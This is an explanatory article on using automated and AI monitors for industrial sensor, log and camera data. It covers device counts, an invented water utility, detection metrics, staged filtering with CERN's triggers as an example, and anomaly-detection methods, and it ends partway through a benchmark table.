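# Using AI to monitor machine data that people cannot review, and securing the AI that does it

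## Why connected devices produce more data than people can review

Factories, power grids, hospitals and water companies run on sensors, meters, cameras, servers, and controllers that open valves and start pumps. These devices automatically record what they measure and do, and the continuous flow of records is called a machine data stream. The first sign of a failing pump or an intruder often appears in this stream, but most large installations produce far more data than people can read, so software reads it instead. A monitor is the whole automated system that reads a stream and decides what to show a person or act on. Many monitors now use machine learning to work out from past data what normal looks like, while older systems followed rules that an engineer wrote.

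Three invented records from the same night give an idea of the material:

- **A sensor reading.** `2026-10-05 03:12:40, PT-0417, pressure, 4.82, bar, good`. This gives the time, the sensor, the quantity, the value, the unit and a flag for the sensor's own condition, in 55 characters.
- **A line from a network log.** `2026-10-05 03:12:41, office-laptop-22, pump-controller-08, port 502, 12 bytes, accepted`. A laptop in the office sent a short message to the computer that runs a pump, over the channel that Modbus, a common industrial protocol, uses. Twelve bytes are enough for a command that changes a setting on the pump. A harmless request to read that setting is also 12 bytes long.
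- **A camera frame.** Camera 12, 03:12:41, a picture of about 2 million pixels. It shows a fence and a dark shape that could be a person or a fox. At 25 frames a second the camera takes 2.16 million such pictures a day.

Operators monitor these data streams for faults (a leak, a worn bearing, a sensor stuck at one value), attacks (an unauthorized change to a controller's settings) and danger to people (a worker too close to a moving machine). AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now add another stream in the form of their activity logs. The market research firm IoT Analytics argues that companies will need to trace every automated change in a plant, fleet or building from end to end.

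### How many devices, and how much data

Connected devices make up the Internet of Things (IoT). IoT Analytics estimates their number at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier, with 45% of them in businesses. The firm expects 39 billion in 2030, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). Growth at the yearly rate implied by that forecast would bring the total close to 24 billion by the end of 2026, though this is a calculation and not the firm's own forecast. Mreža's *Broj IoT veza porastao je za 13 % u 2025*, a Croatian report, gives the firm's 2026 forecast only for devices on mobile networks, which it expects to grow from 4.7 billion in 2025 to 5.4 billion.

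Other analysts' estimates are close to the 21.1 billion figure. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 21 billion for the end of 2025, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gives 22.3 billion. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, gives a little more than 4 billion for the same year, and Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT reached new heights in 2025* (2026) gives about 4.8 billion, but these smaller figures cover only devices on mobile and other long-range networks. Ericsson counts 4.9 billion devices on long-range networks and 17.5 billion on short-range ones such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which explains most of the difference.

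World totals of connected devices are a poor guide to how much data a monitor has to read, because they omit many industrial instruments and include many consumer devices. IoT Analytics' *Connected IoT device market update* (2024) counts each gateway, a box that collects data from many sensors and passes them on, but not every sensor behind it. It also excludes computers and phones. For 2023 it counted 16.6 billion devices and left out 23.4 billion wired ones, including industrial instruments, security cameras and smoke detectors. On average, 33 of these sat behind each wired gateway, and in a factory there can be more than 100. Almost 60% of the devices in Transforma Insights' count belong to consumers, and that count includes connected televisions and smart speakers.

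Forecasts from a few years ago need even more care. *Growth in Connected IoT Devices Expected to Generate 79.4ZB of Data*, published by the research firm IDC in June 2019, predicted that 41.6 billion devices would generate 79.4 zettabytes (79.4 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2025. The later counts come to about half as many devices.

IDC seems more likely to have overestimated growth than to have counted different things, though its definition of a device leaves some room for doubt. Adding the omitted wired devices to IoT Analytics' total for 2023 gives 40 billion, which is close to IDC's number. However, IDC defined a device as something that can connect on its own and exchange data in both directions over the internet, and a sensor that depends on a gateway does not obviously fit that definition. IoT Analytics also made a forecast for 2025, in 2018, and IoT Business News reports that it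 was off by only about 400 million devices.

IDC's figure of 79.4 zettabytes is harder to check, because the later counts are of devices, not bytes. Baburajan K (2026) writes in *Ericsson Mobility Report* that the world's mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 2.7 zettabytes a year, so IDC's figure is about 29 times as large. The total also depends on what counts as data. An older forecast, ABI Research's *Data Captured by IoT Connections to Top 1.6 Zettabytes in 2020*, separates the data that devices generate from the data captured for storage or analysis. It describes the captured part as a tiny fraction, since devices and gateways discard most of what they produce, and says that more than 90% of that fraction stays on local equipment. IDC's growth rate implies about 22 zettabytes for 2020, fourteen times ABI's 1.6 zettabytes.

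For a person who has to read the records, the number of records matters more than their size. IDC expected video surveillance to produce most of the data by volume, and its forecast works out to about 5 gigabytes per device per day. A pressure sensor that sends the 55-character record above every 10 seconds produces less than half a megabyte a day, roughly one eleven-thousandth of that.

### The example utility

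The example utility is an invented water company with 50,000 sensors for pressure, flow, tank level and water quality. Each sensor sends a reading every 10 seconds, which adds up to 8,640 readings per sensor and 432 million in total every day. This number of sensors is plausible. IoT Analytics reports that the Japanese company Hitachi uses AI agents to monitor and maintain 30,000 industrial assets, and one asset, such as a large pump, can carry several sensors. If all 50,000 sensors were wired, at the average of 33 to a gateway, IoT Analytics would include the whole utility in its world total as about 1,500 devices, counting one per gateway.

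The readings are easy to store, but there are too many for people to review. At 55 bytes each, a day of readings comes to about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A single security camera at 4 megabits a second produces nearly twice as much. A person who checked one reading a second through an eight-hour shift, without a break, would cover 28,800. Checking them all would take 15,000 people a day, 5,000 on each of three shifts, or a staff of 21,000 if everyone had two days off a week. Reviewing network logs and camera footage would take additional people.

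If the utility read only a random sample, a few thousand readings would show fairly accurately what share of all readings carry a fault flag. Sampling works well for common, long-lasting conditions, but most of the problems a monitor is meant to catch are rare and brief. A ten-minute fault on one sensor produces 60 of the day's 432 million readings. One person reading 28,800 at random would have a 0.4% chance of seeing any of those 60, and a hundred people would have about a one in three chance. Anyone who did see one would still have to recognise a single number as odd without seeing the readings around it.

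Some problems also leave very little time to respond. A pump that runs dry can ruin its seals within minutes, and a worker who steps into the path of a machine has only seconds. Reviewing a sample of yesterday's records would come too late to prevent the harm in either case. People watching the data live would do better, but they would still have to notice the problem, decide it was real and reach somebody who could act.

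Even if the utility hired all 15,000 people, it would still miss things, because much of what matters shows only when somebody compares several streams. In the three records from 03:12, the pressure of 4.82 bar is ordinary, the laptop may belong to an engineer on call, and the shape at the fence may well be a fox. If no engineer was on call that night, the three together justify a phone call to the site, but with thousands of people sharing the reading, each record would probably go to a different person. Sensor readings also need to be compared with each other. A drop in pressure could be a burst main or a fire crew drawing on a hydrant, and the flow and pressure elsewhere on the network help to tell which. Fifty thousand sensors make about 1.25 billion possible pairs. Engineers can greatly reduce that number because they know which pairs are on the same pipe, but somebody still has to compare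 the remaining pairs every 10 seconds.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Software can do that comparison, so it is practical to have software score everything and people review what scores high. The detector is the part of the monitor that does the scoring. It gives each item, such as an hour of readings from one sensor or a group of sensors, a number for how unusual or suspicious it is. When the number passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert. An event is a real fault or attack that the monitor is meant to catch.

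Alerts and events do not match up perfectly. A false alarm is an alert with no event behind it. A miss is an event that raised no alert, or one whose alert somebody wrongly closed. Suppose that the example utility had 20 events in a month, that its monitor raised 50 alerts, and that 15 of these had an event behind them, a different one each time:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 15 caught | 35 false alarms |
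| **No alert** | 5 misses | everything else |

Recall is the share of events that the monitor catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to an event, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Neither measure uses the bottom right cell, because events are so rare among the items checked that a detector that never raised an alert would be right almost every time.

Researchers often combine the two scores into one, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

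F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The utility's F1 score is 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary average. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two scores, so a detector needs both good precision and good recall to score well. A detector that raised an alert on every item would have perfect recall and almost no precision, giving it an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 score close to zero.

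The F1 score weights precision and recall equally, which is an important weakness for a water company. A second detector might raise only 8 alerts in the month, 6 of them for real events, and miss the other 14 events. Its precision would be 75% and its recall 30%, the reverse of the first detector's, so its F1 score would also be 0.43. The first detector sends staff out on 35 false alarms, while the second leaves 14 faults or attacks undetected. Few utilities would be indifferent between the two if one of those missed events could be contaminated drinking water, but they couldn't see this difference in a comparison that gives only F1 scores.

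It also matters whether a score describes the detector alone or the whole monitor, including the staff who review its alerts. If hurried staff wrongly close 3 of the 15 correct alerts, those events are missed, and recall falls from 75% for the detector to 60% for the whole monitor. A supplier who tests only the software will report 75%.

Some numbers in the table are also harder to obtain than others. Staff can work out precision if they investigate all 50 alerts properly and find the cause of each. The 5 misses are much harder to count. That number is given in an invented example, but a real utility could count all its misses only by searching the part of the stream that nobody read, which is the work it bought the monitor to avoid. Some misses come to light anyway, as when a customer phones about a flooded street, but an intruder who gets into a controller and changes nothing for a year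 may never be discovered. Until somebody finds a way to estimate the misses, a working monitor's recall and F1 score are guesses.

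## Deciding what to keep and what to discard

Some misses happen because nobody recognised a warning in the data, and others because the monitor had already thrown the warning away. Most large monitors work in stages, each of which passes on only part of what it receives. The usual order is:

1. Software in or near the device filters the measurements and sends some of them on.
2. A central detector scores what arrives and raises alerts.
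3. An investigator gathers the records around each alert and looks for a cause. This used to be a junior member of staff, and is now often a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read records and write up what it finds.
4. A person reviews the alerts that remain and decides what to do.

### What each stage costs and loses

In principle, a language model could read everything, making the first two stages unnecessary. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. If the example utility trimmed each reading to about 10 tokens, its 432 million daily readings would come to 4.3 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, that would cost about $8,600 a day, or a little over $3 million a year. Prices vary widely between models, so a current list price would give a better estimate. The full 55-character record would probably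 take about three times as many tokens as the trimmed reading.

Nearly all of that money would go toward confirming that readings were normal, which simple arithmetic can do for almost nothing. If comparing a reading with its expected range takes a microsecond, one processor core can check the whole day's readings in about seven minutes.

The language model then reads only the data around the alerts. The utility's monitor raised 50 alerts in the month described earlier. If the model reads an hour of data from the 50 nearest sensors for each alert, it reads 18,000 readings, or 180,000 tokens, per alert. At the same price, that costs 36 cents per alert, or $18 for the month. An employee who earns $50 an hour and spends half an hour on each alert costs $25 per alert.

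| Stage | Assumed cost per item | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at the device | Close to nothing per measurement | Detail within and between the readings it sends |
| Central detector | A microsecond of computing per reading | Everything that scores below the threshold |
| Language model | 36 cents per alert | Alerts it closes as harmless |
| Person | $25 per alert | Alerts the person closes as harmless |

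Data lost at the device is the easiest loss to overlook. A pressure sensor that sends a reading every 10 seconds may measure 10 times a second and send the average. If a valve slams shut and the pressure jumps by 6 bar for half a second, the average rises by only 0.3 bar. A surge like that can crack a pipe, but the utility receives an unremarkable reading of 5.12 bar instead of 4.82, and no later stage can recover the surge from that average. Sending the highest and lowest values along with the average would have preserved the surge and added only a few bytes.

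These losses accumulate. Suppose that in the month with 20 events, averaging at the devices had removed all trace of 2 of them. The detector raised alerts on 15 of the other 18, the language model wrongly closed 2 of those alerts, and a hurried member of staff closed 1 more. The recall of the whole monitor is the product of the shares that each stage passed on:

18/20 × 15/18 × 13/15 × 12/13 = 12/20, or 60%

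The result can never be higher than the share at the worst stage.

The stages that use the least computing come first, and it usually makes sense to let them pass data they are unsure about. This adds a little computing later, but when a device filter discards too much, it causes misses that nobody can find afterwards. However, the first stage makes by far the most decisions, usually with the least information.

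### Filtering at the device or centrally

Engineers can put a detector at several points in an industrial network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries wrote together, sets out where AI is already in use or could be. Operational technology (OT) means computers that measure and control physical processes. The guidance follows the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels:

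| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move valves and pumps | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one process or production line | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
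| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; joint analysis of OT and office data to find threats |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. In the pipeline above, the device filter would sit at level 0 or 1, the detector at level 2 or higher, and the language model on the business side, ideally receiving data over a one-way link out of the control network.

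Processing data on the device avoids the delay of sending it to a distant server. A camera that stops a machine when a worker steps too close should not wait for a server or depend on a network connection. For a slow leak, a few seconds' delay makes no difference.

The bandwidth needed depends on the type of data. All 50,000 of the utility's sensors together send only about 2.2 megabits a second, so filtering their readings gains little if they are wired. Filtering helps more with battery-powered radio sensors, because every transmission shortens the battery's life. A hundred cameras would produce 4.3 terabytes a day, so video is worth filtering before it is sent.

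Filtering at the device can also protect privacy. A camera that sends only "person at the fence, 03:12" reveals less about passers-by than one that sends the footage. However, if the camera mistook a fox for a person, nobody at the centre can correct the mistake without the footage.

Neither arrangement is clearly safer from tampering. An intruder who opens a roadside cabinet may be able to change both a sensor's readings and the filter that should report them. The utility also has to keep the filter software up to date in thousands of places. Central servers are easier to guard, but one break-in exposes far more. CISA's guidance warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage to the physical process.

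Central filtering is much better for comparing streams. No single device could have connected the pressure reading, the laptop's message and the shape at the fence at 03:12. Data that stay on a device may be hard to analyse at all. In its forecast for 2020, ABI Research said locally handled data had been largely inaccessible for analysis until then.

For the example utility, these considerations favour sending every reading from the wired sensors to the centre and filtering only video and other bulky streams at the device. Emergency stops should work locally in any case.

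### How CERN discards most of its data

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a much harder version of this problem. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) drives bunches of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them cross inside large instruments. One of these instruments, the Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), has nearly 100 million data channels. Its physicists look for rare collision products, such as the Higgs boson, among vast numbers of ordinary ones.

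Bunches of protons cross inside CMS about 30 million times a second on average, and dozens of protons can collide at each crossing. A filter called a trigger decides which crossings to record. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) gives the latest published rates. The level-1 trigger, built from custom electronics, has about 4 microseconds to decide and uses only coarse information from part of the instrument. It passes on at most 110,000 crossings a second, so it discards at least 99.6%. The high-level trigger, which is software on a large computer farm, then examines the full data. During a typical period of beam in 2024, it stored roughly 7,000 crossings a second, or about one in 4,300 of the original crossings. Many descriptions still give 1,000 a second, which was the target for standard data between 2015 and 2018.

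CMS cannot keep the data from every crossing. One crossing took up about 0.65 megabytes after compression, according to *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024), so 30 million crossings a second would produce about 20 terabytes every second, or 1.7 exabytes a day. That is more than a fifth of the daily traffic on the world's mobile networks at the rate Baburajan K reported.

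The same paper shows why the crude filter has to come first. In a test on 2018 data, the high-level trigger needed 451 milliseconds of processing per crossing. At that speed, its farm of about 30,500 processor cores could handle about 130,000 crossings a second. Without the level-1 trigger, CMS would need about 230 such farms. The software also runs its quick checks first and reconstructs particle tracks later.

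*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) describes two ways CMS keeps data from more crossings without adding computing capacity for immediate processing. In "scouting", the experiment stores only a summary of each crossing, such as the particles that the software identified. In 2018 it recorded 5,000 summaries a second at 8 kilobytes each, using about 6% of the bandwidth taken by the 1,000 full records it stored each second. By 2022 the scouting rate had reached about 30,000 a second. If a summary turns out to be wrong, nobody can go back to the raw measurements. In "parking", the experiment stores the full raw data on tape and processes them when computers are free, often during a shutdown.

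*Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (Simsek, 2026) describes a system that CMS is developing for a later upgrade of the LHC. It would send selected level-1 summaries to a separate computer farm at the LHC's maximum rate of 40 million crossings a second. The level-1 trigger would still discard most of the full data, but the farm would receive a rough account of every crossing.

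### Filters that learn what is ordinary

The level-1 trigger mainly uses rules that select what physicists expect to be interesting, such as two muons (heavier relatives of the electron) above a certain momentum. A collision unlike anything in current theories might match none of them, so CMS added two machine-learned filters, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which score how unusual a collision is.

Both come from autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a few numbers and try to rebuild the original from them. The physicists trained the networks on crossings that CMS had recorded regardless of content. An autoencoder trained this way rebuilds common collisions well and rare ones badly, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score. AXOL1TL uses a list of particles that the electronics have already identified, while CICADA uses an 18-by-14 grid of energy deposits from before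 the particles are identified.

A full autoencoder would have been too slow, so for AXOL1TL the engineers initially ran only the compressing half and calculated a score from its output. For CICADA, they trained a much smaller network to predict the full autoencoder's error. Both produce a score in 50 to 80 nanoseconds.

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two filters selected more than 4 billion collisions in 2024. Almost 740 million of these matched no other level-1 rule and would otherwise have been lost. The ordinary rules were already keeping the rest, about four-fifths of the total. Vami's *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the additional collisions used less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's capacity.

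It is too early to tell whether the extra data contain anything new to physics. Encouragingly, AXOL1TL's selection was enriched in Z bosons, a rare but well-known particle it was not trained to find. However, the CMS Collaboration also reports that both filters tend to select crowded, energetic collisions, most of which the ordinary rules already catch. Changes in the beam or the instrument can also shift the scores, so staff have to monitor the filters continuously and retrain them periodically.

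Learned filters are also weaker than specific rules when people know what they are looking for. In a separate search of stored CMS data, Vami found that all five anomaly-detection methods were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. A water company should therefore keep its fixed rule for low chlorine and run an anomaly detector alongside it.

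CMS introduced AXOL1TL cautiously. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes a duplicate of the final part of the level-1 trigger that receives the same live data but has no control over what CMS records, so engineers could watch a new filter's decisions without losing any data. CMS then ran AXOL1TL at five thresholds, from very loose to very tight, and saved full records only for the tightest.

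*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that a fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, caught a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth did at the same total rate. ATLAS, another large LHC experiment, has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, but was running it at level 1 with only 1 selection a second, against a target of 500.

### How physicists check what they discarded

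Nobody can inspect a discarded collision afterwards, so physicists keep some samples selected without their normal filters. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) describes two methods. A "zero-bias" trigger accepts a crossing, in which two bunches of protons meet, regardless of what it produces. "Prescaling" keeps one in every N crossings that match a rule, so that CMS can run loose rules without filling its storage. Each crossing kept this way represents N matching ones, and physicists can count how many of the kept crossings a stricter rule would have rejected. At the end of 2018, about 250 of the 350 to 400 level-1 rules were prescaled and used for calibration, monitoring and measuring the trigger itself.

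In 2022, ATLAS kept about 10 crossings a second as unselected, or "zero-bias", data, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). That is about one in 3 million, enough to study common collisions but too few for very rare ones.

To test the high-level trigger, ATLAS collects a larger sample without applying that trigger's selection rules. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes collecting about a million crossings in an hour, some chosen by a range of level-1 rules and some at random, and then weighting them to correct for the uneven selection. Physicists can run a proposed set of rules on this sample to predict how much data those rules will let through.

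Nachman and Rubbo (2016), in *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup*, point out another source of unselected data. When the trigger keeps a crossing because of one interesting collision, it also records the dozens of others at the same moment. Physicists can use these extra collisions to set an upper limit on how common an unseen process could be, even one that nobody had thought of when the data were recorded. Even by the end of the upgraded LHC's working life, the sample would be equivalent to less than 1% of the collisions delivered to CMS in 2024.

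A utility can use these methods, but it should discard a smaller share of its data. Physicists draw conclusions from large numbers of similar collisions, so if they lose half the examples of a process, they mainly have to collect data for longer. A water company may get only one chance to notice a particular contamination. An intruder may also study the filter and stay just below its threshold, which is not a risk with particle collisions.

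### A retention rule

The example utility can keep a far larger share of its data than CERN does. A year of its sensor readings comes to about 8.7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, so the utility has little reason to delete any within the year. For video and other streams too large to keep, a reasonable rule has three parts.

1. **Keep a random share of what each filter discards.** The choice should not depend on the filter's score, and an intruder should not be able to predict it. One percent of the footage from 100 cameras is about 43 gigabytes a day. Whole blocks of time are more useful than scattered frames or readings, which lack context. The utility should record the sampling rate too, so that staff who later audit the sample know how much discarded data each block represents. Footage of people also needs a deletion date.

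2. **Keep the raw data around every alert.** This is possible only if the data still exist when the alert arrives. Each device can hold its most recent data and overwrite the oldest, and an alert can tell it to save a copy. A day of footage from one camera takes 43 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The copy should start well before the alert and include neighbouring devices, since the first sign of trouble may have appeared somewhere else. For an intrusion that lasts months, a day of raw data will not reach back far enough, so the utility should keep compact summaries and network logs for much longer.

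3. **Record which version of the filter made each decision.** The record should include the threshold and any other settings in force. CMS introduced about a dozen new sets of high-level rules a year between 2016 and 2018, and it also loosens its filters as the beam weakens over a run. A utility will change its filters less often, but the same problem arises. If alerts fall by half in the week after an update, either the network has become quieter or the new filter is stricter. Staff who know which version was running can apply the old one to the retained sample and compare the results.

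## Choosing a method to detect unusual data

Once the utility decides which data to keep, it needs a way to score how unusual they are. Faults and attacks are rare and often unlike earlier ones, so most detectors learn what normal data look like and give a high score to anything different. A detector may compare a new reading with a fixed limit, other readings, a forecast or a stored example, and this choice determines which problems it can find.

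Unusual data come in several forms. A point anomaly is a single odd reading, such as a pressure of 9 bar between two readings of 5 bar. A sequence anomaly is a stretch of plausible readings with the wrong level or shape, such as those from a tank that stays half full overnight, when it normally refills. Sometimes each sensor's reading is ordinary but the combination is unusual, as when a pump draws full power but no water flows.

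### Fixed limits and control charts

The simplest detector compares each reading with upper and lower limits. An engineer can take the limits from a safety requirement, such as the lowest permitted chlorine level, or from past data. A common choice, the three-sigma rule, sets them at the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely readings normally scatter. For a pressure sensor with a mean of 5.0 bar and a σ of 0.1 bar, the limits are 4.7 and 5.3 bar. The detector catches large changes at once, and the reason for every alert is obvious. However, it misses small changes, however long they last, because it checks each reading alone.

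Control charts, which factories have long used to check product quality, can accumulate evidence over many readings. One type, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, keeps a running average in which recent readings count most:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, z(t−1) is the previous average, and λ is the weight given to the latest reading. The chart raises an alert when z leaves these limits:

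μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The normal mean is μ, and L sets the width of the limits. The square root is included because an average scatters less than single readings do. If λ is 0.2, the square root is √(0.2/1.8), or one third. With L = 3, the limits are 5.0 ± 0.1, or 4.9 and 5.1 bar.

Suppose a leak lowers the pressure to 4.85 bar and keeps it there. Ignoring noise, the average falls like this:

| Reading after the drop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
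|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average z, in bar | 4.970 | 4.946 | 4.927 | 4.911 | 4.899 |

The average passes the limit at the fifth reading, 40 seconds after the first low reading. The three-sigma rule raises no alarm, because 4.85 is well above 4.7. With realistic noise, about one reading in 15 would fall below 4.7, so the three-sigma rule would typically take a few minutes to detect the leak. A smaller λ makes the chart more sensitive to small shifts but slower to detect large ones.

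The formula assumes that the normal mean is steady and that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. Pressure in a real network falls every morning when people shower, so the utility should subtract the usual value for that hour of the week and chart the difference. Even then, with 8,640 readings a day, either rule would raise more than ten false alarms per sensor per day, so the utility would need wider limits.

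### Isolation forests

An isolation forest can take several measurements together, such as the pressure, flow and tank level at one moment. The program picks a measurement and a cut-off value at random, splits the data there, and repeats this within each part until every point is alone. A point far from the others usually ends up alone after only a few splits. The program builds perhaps a hundred of these trees from random samples and averages the number of splits, h, that each point needed. The usual score is:

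score = 2^(−h/c)

Here, c is the average number of splits expected to isolate a point in a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 points. A typical point scores around 0.5, while a point isolated after an average of 4 splits scores 0.76.

Isolation forests are quick, need no labelled examples, and are good at finding rare values and some rare combinations of values. But if they receive single moments rather than stretches of data, they don't use the order of the readings, so shuffling a day's readings would not change any score. *TAB*, a large comparison of detectors (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), also notes that isolation forests struggle when anomalies are densely packed. For example, a sensor stuck at one value for a week produces 60,000 identical readings. If the forest learns from that week, those readings may be harder to isolate than normal ones.

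### Rebuilding the data from a summary

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few patterns in how a set of measurements usually vary together. It then describes each new reading using only those patterns, and the size of what is left over is the reading's anomaly score.

For example, two pressure sensors on the same main might normally rise and fall together by the same amount. A single pattern, "both up or both down", then covers almost all of their variation. If both read 0.2 bar above their means, PCA rebuilds the pair exactly and the score is zero. If one reads 0.2 bar high and the other 0.2 bar low, the closest fit to the pattern is both sensors at their means, and the error is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28 bar. Each sensor is still within its own three-sigma limits, but the pair is clearly wrong.

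PCA misses the opposite case. If a pump stops and both pressures drop by 0.5 bar, the pair still fits the pattern and the score is again zero. A fixed limit would catch this drop immediately, which is a good reason to run both methods. PCA can also work on a single sensor by treating a window of, say, 100 successive readings as 100 measurements. It then learns the shapes the readings usually follow.

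Autoencoders, the networks behind the CMS anomaly filters, can learn more complicated relationships, such as the way a pump's power rises with its speed. But *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos et al., 2026) describes a basic flaw in using them as detectors. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so a large enough one can learn to copy whatever it receives, including faults, and its error stays low when it should rise. Faults in the training data make this worse because the network is then trained to reproduce them.

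### Forecasting the next reading

A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from recent ones. Its score is the residual, the gap between the forecast and the actual reading. The forecaster may be a simple statistical formula or a neural network, and it can also use the time of day or readings from other sensors. Forecasting suits data with a strong daily pattern, where a flow that is normal at 8 a.m. would be alarming at 3 a.m.

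The main weakness is that the forecast can adapt to the fault. The simplest forecaster predicts that the next reading will equal the last one. When the pressure drops from 5.0 to 4.85 bar and stays there, its residual is 0.15 bar once and then zero, so a leak that lasts a month produces only one modest score. A forecaster that uses more past readings adapts more slowly, but a gradual leak may never produce a large residual. Moya-Mota and colleagues point out that the method also gives high scores to normal data that are hard to predict. For example, the flow to a factory with irregular shifts could cause constant false alarms.

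### Comparing with stored examples

Another approach cuts a series into windows and measures how far each window is from the most similar one. The matrix profile, a well-known version, does this for every window in the series. It can find an odd shape that nobody has described in advance. But it can miss a fault that happens twice, because the two occurrences closely match each other. Comparing new data only with a stored set of normal windows avoids this problem, if those windows really are normal.

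Many recent detectors use a neural network to turn each window into a short list of numbers, then compare those lists. Moya-Mota and colleagues note that some of these methods rescale each window before comparing it, which removes information about its level. A day with the usual ups and downs at half the usual pressure could then look normal.

### Sequence models for logs

Logs are mostly text, so they need different treatment. Software first strips out the parts that vary, such as names, addresses and times, and gives each remaining type of message a number. A sequence model then learns which types usually follow which, and scores each new message by how unlikely it was. A common score is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that message. A message with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 scores about 10.

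Suppose that engineers always log in, read a setting, change it and read it again. The model will give a high score to a change with no login before it. It will miss problems in the details that the software stripped out, because commands to run a pump at 60% and at 160% of its rated speed are the same type of message. An intruder who follows the engineers' usual routine will also look normal. A software update can cause many false alarms, since its new messages look unlikely until somebody retrains the model.

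No model can make up for information missing from the log. The network record from 03:12 doesn't show whether the laptop read a setting or changed one, so the utility would have to start recording the type of command.

### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models are neural networks already trained on large collections of series from many fields. TimesFM and Chronos forecast, while MOMENT fills in hidden parts of a series. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos used the forecasting models as detectors by sliding them along each series and taking the squared difference between the forecast and actual values as the anomaly score. The operator does not have to train a model, which is useful for a new sensor with little past data.

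These models share the weaknesses of other forecasters. In Liu and Paparrizos' tests, TimesFM and Chronos ranked first and third on point anomalies but did poorly on long sequences. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that forecasting error peaks at the boundaries of an anomaly, so it recommends such models for finding when a process changed.

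Models that have not been trained on the operator's data still have limited accuracy. *Reverso* (2026) tested a pretrained forecaster on 250 series that each contain one labelled anomaly. The anomaly was among the top 1% of scores in 35% of the series, the top 3% in half of them, and the top 10% in 75%. The example utility has 1.2 million sensor-hours to score each day, so flagging the top 1% would produce 12,000 daily alerts.

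### When a classifier is the better choice

If the utility has enough labelled examples of a fault, it should consider an ordinary classifier. A classifier learns what separates faulty data from normal data, whereas an anomaly detector reacts to any departure from normal data, even a harmless one. Knowing what to look for helps, as it did in Vami's search of CMS data.

Classifiers suit faults that recur in a similar form and are reliably recorded, such as bearing wear that a mechanic confirms by opening the pump. Qiu and colleagues report that researchers seldom use classifiers on time series because labelled anomalies are rare. At 20 events a month, the utility would collect 240 in a year. If these fell evenly into 12 kinds, it would have 20 of each, or about 13 for training after setting a third aside for testing. That might be enough for a fault with a very clear signature. The utility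 may have no examples of a successful attack, so it would still need an anomaly detector alongside the classifier.

### What large benchmarks have found

A benchmark runs many detectors on the same labelled series. Liu and Paparrizos built one called TSB-AD, which contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Of the series, 870 have one channel, such as one sensor, and 200 have several. They tested 40 detectors, using 350 single-channel and 180 multi-channel series for the final comparison.

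The main measure is VUS-PR (volume under the surface, precision–recall). Plotting a detector's precision against its recall at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds. VUS-PR averages that area over a range of tolerances, so a detector still gets some credit if its anomaly score rises slightly before or after the labelled event. A perfect detector has a VUS-PR of 1, while a random one gets roughly the share of readings that belong to events, which is about 0.05 in these series, or a little more because of the tolerance.

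The 2024 scores below are from Liu and Paparrizos, and those for 2026 are from Moya-Mota and colleagues, who developed LEAP:

| Detector | Year of result | One channel | Several channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (on windows for one channel) | 2024 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 2024 | 0.39 | – |
| Simple neural forecaster (CNN) | 2024 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Isolation forest | 2024 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
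| TimesFM, pretrained | 2024 | 0.30 | – |
| Autoencoder | 2024 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
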